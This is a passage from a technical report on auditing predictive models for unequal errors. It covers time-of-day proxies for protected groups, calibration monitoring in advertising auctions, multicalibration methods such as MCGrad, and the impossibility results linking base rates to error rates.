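Much of this signal came from how much people called and texted, regardless of the hour. Felbo and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the cells of the grids, which removes the timing but keeps the totals. In a simpler version of the model, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% for sex and from 60.7% to 54.0% for age. Timing therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 22 percentage points the model gained over guessing for sex, and 6.7 of the 25 for age. The study did not include the reverse test, which would keep timing and remove volume, and would be more useful to an auditor.

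An auditor who sorts single events by hour also has far less information than the study had. Its data held more than 250 million records, or about 17 per person per day, whereas a purchase at 11 p.m. is a single entry. The study is therefore evidence that habits built up over weeks are informative about sex and age, but not that one timestamp is.

Work is one reason people keep different hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Flexibilities and Work Schedules* (2026), 15% of American employees in 2024–25 usually worked something other than a regular daytime schedule. That includes 5% who worked evenings and 3% who worked nights, while the rest had rotating, split or irregular shifts. The share was 16% among men and 13% among women, and 23% among part-time workers and 13% among full-time workers. It was 40% in leisure and hospitality, where pay is generally low.

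The evidence on race is older. The Population Reference Bureau used 2006 census survey data to compare when people arrive at work. White workers were the least likely to start between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m. Black workers were over-represented among those starting in the evening and at night, and Latino workers were the most over-represented group among those starting between midnight and 6 a.m. The pattern may have changed since then.

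For sex, these differences are too small to be much help. In a workforce with equal numbers of men and women, these percentages would make men 55% of the people on non-daytime schedules and 49% of those on daytime schedules. As in mixed districts, the gap in error rates would shrink. If schedule itself has no effect on errors, a 15-point gap between men and women would become a 0.9-point gap between the two groups of workers.

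That calculation requires knowing people's schedules, but the auditor only knows when they clicked. A nurse on a night shift may be too busy to shop at 3 a.m. and may order furniture at 2 p.m., when most office workers are at their desks. So the auditor cannot assume that the night segment contains more night workers than the afternoon segment.

### Night orders and unpaid bills

The time of day can help to predict behaviour, whatever it reveals about groups. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods with an invoice, so each order is in effect a short loan. They counted a customer as defaulting if the shop passed the debt to a collection agency after three reminders. Among 254,819 orders from customers with a credit bureau score, the default rate was more than twice as high at night as in the afternoon.

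| Time of order | Orders | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 6,913 | 1.97% |
| 6 a.m. to noon | 46,601 | 1.09% |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 92,756 | 0.89% |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 108,549 | 0.85% |

The night effect barely shrank when Berg and colleagues adjusted for credit score, device, email provider, age, sex, region, month, and the type and size of the order. The adjusted odds of default were still about twice as high at night as in the evening. The hour was also only weakly associated with age (0.06) and device (0.04), on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

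So the hour was not simply a proxy for age or sex at this shop. Berg and colleagues suggest that it reflects character, such as self-control. But they did not adjust for ethnicity, disability or occupation, so shift work could still partly explain the pattern.

The hour of an order therefore helps predict default and may also be a proxy for a protected attribute. A lender has a sound commercial reason to give night orders a worse score, but doing so would count against a group whose jobs keep its members up late, including those who always pay. Even among the shop's night customers, 98% did not default.

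These figures are base rates, and a higher default rate at night does not mean that the shop's model made more mistakes at night. The data cannot show whether it did, because the shop did not let customers buy on invoice if their predicted default rate was above 10%, and Berg and colleagues' data leave out everyone it refused. Like any lender, the shop never learned which of the refused customers would have paid, so an auditor cannot compute the false positive rate. The auditor cannot compute the false negative rate either, because although the model failed to flag about 136 night orders that ended in default, nobody knows how many defaults it prevented. The table would look the same even if the shop had refused many more reliable customers at night than in the afternoon.

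### The dispute over night driving

Car insurers offer a more direct case, because many of them base premiums partly on the time of day a customer drives. In telematics programmes, a phone app or a device in the car records how a customer drives, and the insurer adjusts the premium accordingly. Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You* found that, of the ten largest American car insurers, all except USAA used the time of day in 2021.

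Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America told Consumer Reports that this "punishes people who work the third shift", and that time of day can be a proxy for race because people of colour hold a disproportionate share of these jobs. In *Watch Where You're Going*, Heller and DeLong (2021) argue that any programme that uses time of day needs some way to show that it is not acting as a proxy for race.

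The insurers' main reply is that driving at night is more dangerous. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry-funded research centre, pointed to government data showing more crashes overnight because of drowsy driving. Travelers said its own claims followed the same pattern. Friedlander also argued that emergency room doctors and nurses who work overnight pay high premiums too. That is a weak answer to Heller, since a charge can fall mostly on one group even if some doctors and nurses also pay it.

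The crash argument is much stronger, and it may well apply to shift workers, who often drive home tired. But the higher average risk at night may not apply equally to all night drivers. A cleaner leaving a hospital at 2 a.m. is on the road at the same time as people leaving bars. To check whether the factor overcharges shift workers, an insurer would have to compare their predicted and actual claims with those of other night drivers. Neither Heller nor Friedlander cited such a comparison.

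Insurers can also define the risky hours more narrowly. In most states, Progressive's programme reduced discounts only for routine weekend driving between midnight and 4 a.m., so it did not penalise people for commuting to night shifts during the week. Another insurer, Farmers, would not tell Consumer Reports which hours it counted. The public seems to share Heller's unease. In a 2019 survey by a Stanford sociologist, about three-quarters of respondents thought it at least somewhat fair for insurers to use collision history or speeding tickets, but fewer than a third thought the same about the time of day someone drives.

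Mileage is the only telematics data California lets insurers use. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would have let drivers opt in to wider monitoring, but as amended in July it listed the time of driving among data "unrelated to safe driving" and banned insurers from collecting it. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* reports that a Senate committee held the bill in August, which ended its chances for the year. One of Heller and DeLong's objections in the Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) was that the bill did not require insurers to test for disparate impact. The ban on collecting times would have stopped insurers from directly charging shift workers more for driving at night, but it would also have prevented anyone from checking whether the remaining factors, such as hard braking, treated night drivers differently.

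### Events, people and other things that change at night

Unlike a district segment, which contains people, an hour segment contains events. A customer who visits a site at noon, 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. falls into three segments, and heavy users count many times. If one willing customer opens the invented lender's app 30 times in a night and the model misses the customer each time, that person alone adds 30 misses. The usual standard-error formulas treat these as 30 independent observations, which makes the night rate look more certain than it is. The auditor should calculate the uncertainty by person instead.

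Timestamps can also distort the comparison, because many companies log events in a single time zone. If a company uses New York time, a click at 10 p.m. in Los Angeles is logged as 1 a.m. An auditor who doesn't convert timestamps to each user's local time will partly be comparing regions.

People may use different devices at different hours, and a model can be less accurate for some devices than for others. The furniture shop's default rate was 2.14% for orders from mobile phones and 0.74% for orders from desktop computers. Hour and device were almost unrelated in that shop's orders, but an auditor should check this on each service. People's intent may also differ by hour, which is harder to check. Someone who looks at loans at midnight may be idly browsing or may have just opened an alarming bill.

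In advertising, competing bids can also change the measured error rate. In the invented auction from the first section, the model's estimate was too low, so the lender's bid was worth only 4 cents and lost to the shoe shop's. If the shoe shop has spent its daily budget by midnight and the best remaining rival bid is worth 3 cents, the same user now sees the loan ad, despite the same mistaken prediction. An auditor who counts a miss whenever a willing customer does not see the ad will then find a lower false negative rate at night, although the model is as wrong as before. Recent segments may also look worse than they are, because some purchases happen days after the click.

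### Separating the hour from the person

An auditor can deal with some of these problems by classifying people as well as events. Each visit has an event hour, when it took place, and each person has habitual hours, when they are usually active. The auditor measures habitual hours over an earlier period so that the visits under audit do not determine the classification.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's model now scores every visit to the lender's app. In a trial, the lender shows the offer on every visit, and 1,500 visits lead to a response. The lender has already classified each user as a day user or a night user from the previous three months of activity. The table gives the share of these 1,500 visits that the model fails to flag, under two explanations.

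| Invented example | Responding visits | Missed if only the person matters | Missed if only the hour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day users, daytime visits | 800 | 25% | 28% |
| Day users, night visits | 100 | 25% | 37% |
| Night users, daytime visits | 200 | 40% | 28% |
| Night users, night visits | 400 | 40% | 37% |
| All daytime visits | 1,000 | 28% | 28% |
| All night visits | 500 | 37% | 37% |
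| All visits by day users | 900 | 25% | 29% |
| All visits by night users | 600 | 40% | 34% |

An auditor who compares only event hours finds error rates of 28% and 37% in both cases, and so cannot tell which explanation is correct. Comparing only habitual hours is not enough either, because night users make more of their visits at night. Error rates for night users and day users therefore differ by 5 percentage points even when the user has no effect on errors.

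The first four rows do separate the explanations. If the person is what matters, night users have a higher rate than day users at the same hour. If the hour matters, the same kind of user has a higher rate at night. Both can be true, so a fuller description is

$$m_{gh} = m_0 + a_g + b_h + c_{gh},$$

where $m_{gh}$ is the false negative rate for users of type $g$ at hour $h$, and $m_0$ is the rate for day users in the daytime. The term $a_g$ is the extra rate for night users, $b_h$ is the extra rate at night, and $c_{gh}$ is any further difference when night users visit at night. If only the person matters, $a_g$ is 15 points for night users and the other two terms are zero. If only the hour matters, $b_h$ is 9 points at night and the others are zero.

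Many people use a service both by day and by night. This overlap causes trouble in a simple comparison of segments, but it also lets an auditor compare error rates for the same people at different times. This is an advantage over districts, where each user has one home address and so appears in only one segment.

The design still relies on limited data. Only 100 of the invented visits are night visits by day users, so the standard error of their error rate is 4 to 5 percentage points even if every visit comes from a different person. New users have no history, and occasional users have too little to show a habit. Day users may also have unusual reasons for visiting at night, so part of the apparent effect of the hour may be due to their intent.

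A company can reduce that last problem with an experiment. It could randomly split its day users into two halves, send one half an offer at noon and the other the same offer at 11 p.m., and do the same with its night users. Within each type of user, the two halves should resemble each other, so a difference in their error rates must come from the hour or from chance. An outside auditor usually cannot run such an experiment.

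### From night users to protected groups

Even a clear finding that the model serves night users badly applies only to night users, who may include students, bakers, parents of newborns and people who sleep poorly. To estimate a racial group's error rate from it, the auditor needs to know the group's share of night users and of day users, which official statistics do not supply for a website's customers. Time-use diaries could provide a rough substitute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' schedule figures come from a supplement to the American Time Use Survey, which also asks people how they spent the previous day. The auditor would then have to assume, as with districts, that members of a group who keep late hours face the same error rates as members who do not.

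Hardly any published work tests whether time of day is a good enough proxy for this purpose. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the gap in a model's error rates between hours with the true gap between groups. Felbo and colleagues show that patterns of activity predict sex and age, but they don't show that an audit based on those patterns would be accurate.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) concludes that audits using imputed race, a more familiar proxy than time of day, can hide real disparities. They can also produce false ones when the proxy's mistakes are related to the model's errors. The paper recommends treating proxy tests as a diagnostic tool. Time of day seems especially likely to mislead in these ways, because it can be related to behaviour, device and competition for reasons unrelated to group membership.

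A first test for sex and age would not need new data, because the furniture shop's records contained the time of each order, the customer's sex and, in nearly all cases, the customer's age. A researcher with access to these records could check whether differences in prediction error between night and afternoon matched the differences by sex and age, at least among customers the shop allowed to buy on invoice.

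## Monitoring calibration in segments of live traffic

Companies that run advertising auctions mostly check calibration rather than false positive and false negative rates, because calculating those rates requires a cut-off that separates flagged people from the rest, and an auction has no fixed one. They can check calibration every hour without knowing anyone's race or sex, because their logs hold a prediction and an outcome for every impression (one showing of one ad to one user).

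### Why the exact probability matters

A shop that picks five products for its front page only needs to rank them. It could halve every predicted probability and still show the same five. An advertising platform, however, multiplies its predictions by money. Some advertisers pay only for a conversion, which is a purchase or another action they want. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Probability Matters*, a paper from Alibaba, give the platform's expected revenue from a thousand impressions of such an ad as

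$$1000 \times \hat p_{\text{click}} \times \hat p_{\text{conversion}} \times \text{bid},$$

where $\hat p_{\text{conversion}}$ is the predicted chance that a click leads to a conversion. If both predictions are 20% too high, the expected revenue is 44% too high. Bids based on inflated predictions can lead to overcharged advertisers, as Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, point out. Budget software also relies on the predictions. It compares predicted with actual click rates to decide whether to spend faster or slower.

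The effect on users depends on the direction of the error. If a model underestimates how often people in one segment click on loan ads, those people see fewer loan offers than equally interested people in other segments. If it overestimates, loan ads displace ads they would have preferred. Platforms monitor calibration mainly for revenue, but auditors can use the same figures to find which segments get wrong predictions.

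The AUC, the usual measure of ranking quality, does not measure calibration. It is the chance that the model scores a random person who shows the predicted behaviour higher than a random person who doesn't, so it stays the same if every prediction falls by 10%. In *Field-aware Calibration*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict defaults on loans from an American online lender. Its AUC was high, but it overestimated defaults in some states and underestimated them in others.

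### Measures of miscalibration

The simplest measure is the ratio of predicted to observed events:

$$\frac{\sum_i \hat p_i}{\sum_i y_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the prediction for impression $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the user acted and 0 if not. A ratio of 1.2 means that the model predicted 20% more events than occurred. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, used it to compare two ways of predicting purchases that the buyer keeps, with data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Predicting them directly gave a ratio of 1.24. Predicting purchases and refunds separately gave 1.04.

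A ratio of 1 can hide large errors that cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with some of them by sorting the impressions into bins by predicted probability and averaging the absolute error across bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ impressions fall in bin $m$, and $\bar y_m$ and $\bar p_m$ are the observed rate and the mean prediction in that bin.

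ECE depends on the choice of bins. With 15 bins of equal width, the first covers every prediction up to 6.7%, so an ad system with click rates near 1% would have almost all its traffic in one bin. Narrow bins each contain few impressions, and their chance errors do not cancel because ECE adds up absolute values. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove that if bins keep narrowing as the data grows, so that each still holds few observations, even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE that never falls to zero. They also warn that an analyst can choose the bins to get a convenient answer, which matters if a regulator uses the measure.

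ECE also ignores who the users are. As Pan and colleagues note, a model that predicts the average click rate for everyone gets a nearly perfect ECE. Their field-level calibration error groups impressions by a field in the data, such as state or product category, instead of by score:

$$\text{Field-ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z \Bigl|\sum_{i \in z}(y_i - \hat p_i)\Bigr|,$$

where each value $z$ of the field defines a segment. Wei and colleagues use a relative version that divides each segment's error by its observed rate, so that an error of half a point counts for more where the click rate is 1% than where it is 10%.

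Correcting the overall calibration does little for this measure. On 1.2 billion impressions from Alibaba, Wei and colleagues found a relative error of 0.26 across 969 advertised items. Isotonic regression, a standard method that maps old scores to new ones along a single rising curve, reduced it only to 0.25, because it adjusts all impressions with the same score equally, whichever item they advertise. A method that learns a curve for each item reduced it to 0.16.

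Corrections for different fields can conflict. *Deep Ensemble Shape Calibration* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the shopping platform Shopee, describes a model whose predictions between 1% and 3% are 30% too high for women's shoes but 20% too low for users aged 19 to 26. Lowering the predictions for women's shoes worsens the error for young users.

Field-level error also compares only averages, so within a segment, low scores that are too low can offset high scores that are too high. The estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE) catches this without needing bins. The auditor sorts the impressions from lowest to highest prediction and looks for the unbroken stretch with the largest total error:

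$$\text{ECCE} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{i \le j}\Bigl|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k - \hat p_k)\Bigr|.$$

This is the absolute scale, which measures how large the miscalibration is. The standardised scale divides it by

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_k \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)},$$

the standard deviation that chance alone would give the average error. It measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, give the example of two models that both have an ECCE of 0.05. If that is 20σ for the first and 2σ for the second, the first is clearly miscalibrated, but the second may just have been unlucky. For a calibrated model with plenty of data, the standardised value averages about 1.6.

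### When should 230 clicks raise an alert?

Suppose a segment has 20,000 impressions, each with a predicted click probability of 1%. The expected number of clicks is 200, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 14. The platform observes 230 clicks, which is 2.1 standard deviations above the expected count. A calibrated segment would deviate at least this much in either direction about 3% of the time.

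A deviation of about 2.1 standard errors looks suspicious for a single segment. But if the platform monitors 200 calibrated segments, about seven will deviate that much by chance. The threshold for concern also depends on the measure. The standardised ECCE is based on the worst stretch of impressions, so a calibrated segment reaches 2.1 on that scale about 13% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 200 segments below 5%, the platform tests each one at 0.025%. An alert then requires a count about 3.7 standard deviations from the expected value, which in this example means at least 252 clicks or at most 148. The correction works even if the segments overlap.

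With this correction, the platform will miss real errors. If the true click rate in the invented segment is 1.15%, the model underestimates the click rate by 13%, but the corrected alert has only about an 8% chance of going off. The segment would need roughly 90,000 impressions for the alert to detect an error of this size four times out of five. A team that has time to investigate some false alerts may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false. It ranks the segments from smallest to largest by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a deviation at least as large. With 200 segments and a 10% limit, it finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k \times 0.1/200$ and flags every segment up to that rank.

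Each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, reports that checking ten times at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%, while checking at the 0.5% level each time brought it down to 3%. A platform that checks 200 segments every hour runs 4,800 tests a day, so it may prefer a method designed for continuous monitoring. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes one that controls false alarms however often the platform checks. The method works best for lasting changes, may miss brief ones, and also raises an alarm when calibration improves.

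All these thresholds assume that clicks are independent. As with the hour segments, a few heavy users can break this assumption, so the platform should estimate the standard deviation by user.

Segments need a minimum size. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich et al., 2025) suggests requiring around ten observations. That is far too few for advertising, because ten impressions with a 1% click rate yield an average of 0.1 clicks. A minimum number of expected clicks would make more sense, but any minimum is likely to exclude small minorities, which may be the groups an auditor most wants to check. Merging similar segments or collecting data for longer can bring some of these groups above the minimum.

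Guy and colleagues also offer a way to find segments that nobody thought of. Their program picks a variable at random, splits the users at its median, keeps one half and repeats. This produces hundreds of segments, each of which adds to the number of comparisons.

### Drift

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated as users, ads and prices change. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 40 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014. Liu trained three kinds of model on five days of data and used them to predict clicks on each of the next four days. No model's calibration error grew steadily with time since training, although Liu had expected this.

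A model's measured calibration error also depends on which data the company tests it on. For the simplest model, ECE was only 55–62% as large on randomly chosen impressions from the whole period as on the first day after training. An auditor should therefore ask for results from days after the training period.

Refitting calibration on the latest data after an alert can make it worse. Liu tried this with isotonic regression and with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's scores. Corrections based on the previous six hours made calibration worse in about a third of cases. In a comparison on fixed test data, using twelve hours instead of six reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5, but using 24 hours raised it again. A small sample spread over the twelve hours worked nearly as well as the full data, so the range of hours seems to matter more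 than the number of impressions. One likely reason is that evening users differ from daytime users. This evidence comes from a single old dataset, and the best period may well be different elsewhere.

### Conversions that arrive late

Clicks usually come within seconds, but a purchase may follow days or weeks later. Until then, the log counts the user as someone who did not buy. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, a paper from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, express the problem as

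$$p_o(x) = p_v(x)\,F(o \mid x).$$

Here $p_v$ is the chance of a conversion within the full period $v$, $p_o$ is the chance of one within a shorter period $o$, and $F$ is the share of eventual conversions that arrive within $o$. A low early rate can mean that few people will buy or that they take longer to decide.

Segments can differ in this delay. In the following invented example, the model is right about both.

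| Invented example | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted conversion rate within 30 days | 4% | 4% |
| Actual conversion rate within 30 days | 4% | 4% |
| Share of conversions that arrive on the first day | 80% | 50% |
| Conversion rate observed after one day | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Predicted-to-observed ratio after one day | 1.25 | 2.00 |

After one day, the model seems to overestimate conversions in both segments, and much more in B than in A. If the platform lowers its predictions to match, people in B will see fewer ads because they take longer to buy. Delays also differ between real users. Luo and colleagues found that Taobao users who convert often also tend to pay sooner and after more consistent delays.

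The safest remedy is to wait until the full period has passed, but by then the findings apply to an older version of the model. The auditor can instead divide each segment's early rate by that segment's own share, $F$, which gives the correct 4% for both. Using the pooled share of 65% would give 4.9% and 3.1%, leaving a false gap. The system that Li and colleagues describe estimates delays from features such as the advertiser, the device and the approximate time of the click. If a protected group takes longer to buy than other people with the same values of those features, the correction will miss the difference.

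Refunds also reverse some conversions. Luo and colleagues allowed three days for a purchase and six days in total for a refund, so an auditor who stops after three days would count some purchases that buyers later return.

### Impressions that never happened

Live traffic contains only the ads that won their auctions, which are not a random sample. Fan and colleagues give the example of two ads, each with a true click rate of 50%. The model predicts either 40% or 60% for each, with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The platform shows the ad with the higher prediction, which is 60% three times out of four. The average prediction for the ads it shows is therefore 55%, although their true click rate is 50%.

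Filters before the auction can harm calibration more. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft model that predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search. Because they used relevance labels instead of clicks as the outcome, they could also measure calibration for ads that no user saw. In the two regions they studied, ECE rose from about 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points at the model's output to 7.8 and 8.1 points at the auction, although the model had not changed.

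To see how a filter can do this, take only ads with the same score. Let $d$ be an ad's outcome minus its score, and let $a$ be 1 if the ad survives the filter and 0 if not. The average of $d$ among the surviving ads is then

$$\bar d_{\text{surviving}} = \bar d_{\text{all}} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d, a)}{\text{share of ads that survive}}.$$

The last term is zero if the filter uses only the score, but it can be large if the filter also uses other information that predicts the outcome. Somani and colleagues refitted the calibration on ads that had passed the filter, which reduced ECE at the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The platform also showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, because it had been overestimating the relevance of many of them. Somani and colleagues did not report how the change affected different groups of users.

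Selection makes underestimates particularly hard to find. If the model underestimates a segment's interest in loans, loan ads win fewer auctions there, so the log contains fewer impressions that could reveal the mistake, or none if the ads never win. A platform can collect the missing data by showing a small share of ads at random, regardless of their bids, but an outside auditor has to rely on the platform to do so.

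### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Checking one field at a time can miss an error that affects only young women in one city. Two stronger standards require a model to be right in many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Let $h(X)$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a collection of groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, call a model $f$ multiaccurate with error $\varepsilon$ if

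$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[h(X)(f(X)-Y)]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the mean prediction in each group equals the group's base rate. Similarly, when the field-level error is zero, the mean prediction in each segment of that field equals the segment's base rate.

Multicalibration also requires the predictions to be right at each score:

$$\sum_v \Pr(f(X)=v)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[h(X)(f(X)-Y) \mid f(X)=v]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

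Suppose half the impressions in a segment have a predicted click rate of 1% and half have 3%, but the true rate is 2% for both. The model is multiaccurate for this segment but not multicalibrated. If an ad needs a prediction of at least 2.5% to win its auction, it will reach all of the second half and none of the first, although both halves are equally likely to click.

To measure multicalibration, Tax and colleagues calculate the standardised ECCE in every group and report the largest value. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, this maximum rises with the number of groups, and with 200 separate segments it would typically be about 3.3. Checking every group may be impractical when there are very many. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated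 model.

### How MCGrad works

MCGrad, developed at Meta, corrects an existing model without requiring anyone to list the groups. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. With MCGrad, engineers supply only features, such as age and country, and the program can form groups from them.

It uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and applies a correction to the cases at the end of each branch. The next tree then learns from the errors that remain. The procedure has six steps:

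1. Split the data with known outcomes into a training part and a validation part.
2. Convert the original model's predictions to log-odds, a scale on which corrections can be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.
3. Train a set of trees on the features together with the current prediction. A tree can then find, for example, that predictions between 2% and 3% are too low for users under 26 in one country.
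4. Add the trees' corrections to the current prediction and multiply the result by a constant, usually close to 1, that improves the fit.
5. Measure the error on the validation data. If it has fallen, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new predictions as the input. If it has not, stop and discard the last round.
6. Train again on all the data, using the number of rounds that worked best.

MCGrad needs several rounds because each correction moves some cases to a different score, where the predictions may now be wrong. On some large public datasets it ran for 20 rounds or more. Stopping early prevents the trees from learning chance patterns in the training data. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged. This safeguard can fail if the live traffic later drifts from the validation data.

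The mathematical theory came after the deployment. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the multicalibration error on the training data approaches zero as boosting rounds are added. Its experiments confirm that the method needs early stopping to work well on new data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove a guarantee for every group in a collection, provided that the trees can correct each group within each range of scores. This guarantee applies only after the final predictions are rounded to a limited set of values.

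### MCGrad's results, and what they cover

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On one of its platforms, Tax and colleagues ran randomised A/B tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. MCGrad performed significantly better on 24 of them.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad on test data. MCGrad improved log loss, a general measure of how good the probabilities are, for 88.7% of the models. It improved ECE for 86.0%, and the median reduction was 54%. In a second round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3% and ECE again for 86%. But among the tenth of models with the worst results, ECE rose by at least 8% in the first round and 26% in the second. After examining a sample of the bad results, they attributed them mostly to engineers' mistakes, such as using training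 and test data from different populations.

These are strong results for a method that engineers can use without adjusting it, although they come from the company that built the method. The published production figures describe each model's traffic as a whole, so they do not show whether predictions improved for protected groups such as women, older people or ethnic minorities.

The only results for protected groups come from public datasets. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 of them, with groups based on attributes such as race, gender and age. It reduced multicalibration error by 54% on average, compared with 51% for a rival method that received the list of groups and 16% for isotonic regression. The rival did better on American mortgage data. MCGrad worked without the list, but its inputs included the features that define the groups, including race and gender. The test therefore shows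 that MCGrad can reduce multicalibration error for protected groups without a list of them, but not whether it can do so when the protected attributes are missing from the data.

*MARCO* (2026) describes a calibration problem with conversion predictions at Meta. People click on ads with different intentions, which the platform learns only from the type of click. The paper proves that a single prediction made before the click cannot be calibrated for each intention separately. Meta trained a separate output for each type of click, which removed more than 99% of the calibration error.

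The same problem arises when people with identical inputs behave differently depending on their race or sex. The model gives them the same score, which cannot be right for both groups. Meta could correct its predictions because its logs recorded the type of each click, but a company without group labels has no comparable data to train on.

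## Why a calibrated model can still make unequal errors

Suppose a company obtained group labels and found that its model was perfectly calibrated in each group. The model could still miss far more willing customers in one group than in the other. If the groups' base rates differ, some inequality of this kind is mathematically unavoidable unless the model predicts perfectly.

### How base rates force error rates apart

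The simplest version of the argument uses precision, the share of flagged people who go on to act. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. Of the $pn$ people who act, the model flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pn$, where FNR is the false negative rate. It also flags $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)\,n$ people who do not act, where FPR is the false positive rate. If the precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one, so

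$$\text{FPR}\,(1-p)\,n = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\,(1-\text{FNR})\,p\,n.$$

Dividing by $(1-p)\,n$ gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017) presented in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In an invented example, both groups have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3. The false positive rate is 11.7% (0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7) in the group with a base rate of 20%, and 5.2% (0.111 × 0.667 × 0.7) in the group with a base rate of 10%.

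The lender in the first section had equal false positive rates of 10% despite these same base rates, but its precision was unequal. In group A, 65% of the people it flagged responded, compared with 40% in group B.

The identity explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool's precision was the same for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision and false positive rate for Black defendants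 as for White defendants, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

### The impossibility theorem

Equal precision is different from calibration. If a calibrated model flags people who score 60% or 90%, its precision will be higher in a group with more 90% scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a theorem about the scores themselves, which therefore also applies to advertising auctions with no fixed cut-off. It concerns three conditions:

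- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who do not act have the same average score in both groups.
- People who act have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A model that comes close to meeting all three must also come close to one of these exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the third condition with advertising: a woman who wants to see an ad should get the same predicted probability as a man who wants to see it.

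Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let $c_{fp}$ be the average score of people who do not act, and let $c_{fn}$ be the average amount by which the scores of people who act fall short of 100%. In a group with base rate $\mu$, a calibrated model $f$ satisfies

$$(1-\mu)\,c_{fp} = \mathbb{E}[f(1-Y)] = \mathbb{E}[f(1-f)] = \mathbb{E}[(1-f)Y] = \mu\,c_{fn}.$$

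The middle steps replace $Y$ with $f$ because people with a score of $f$ act at exactly that rate. So $c_{fn}$ is four times $c_{fp}$ when the base rate is 20%, and nine times when it is 10%. The two groups can have the same $c_{fp}$ and the same $c_{fn}$ only if both are zero, which means perfect prediction.

A company might settle for a calibrated model that equalises only one error rate between groups. Pleiss and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible, but only by making predictions worse for the group with the lower error. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The following invented example uses this method to equalise the two groups' average scores for non-responders.

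| Invented example | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Average score of non-responders | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Average score of responders | 68% | 55% | 28% |

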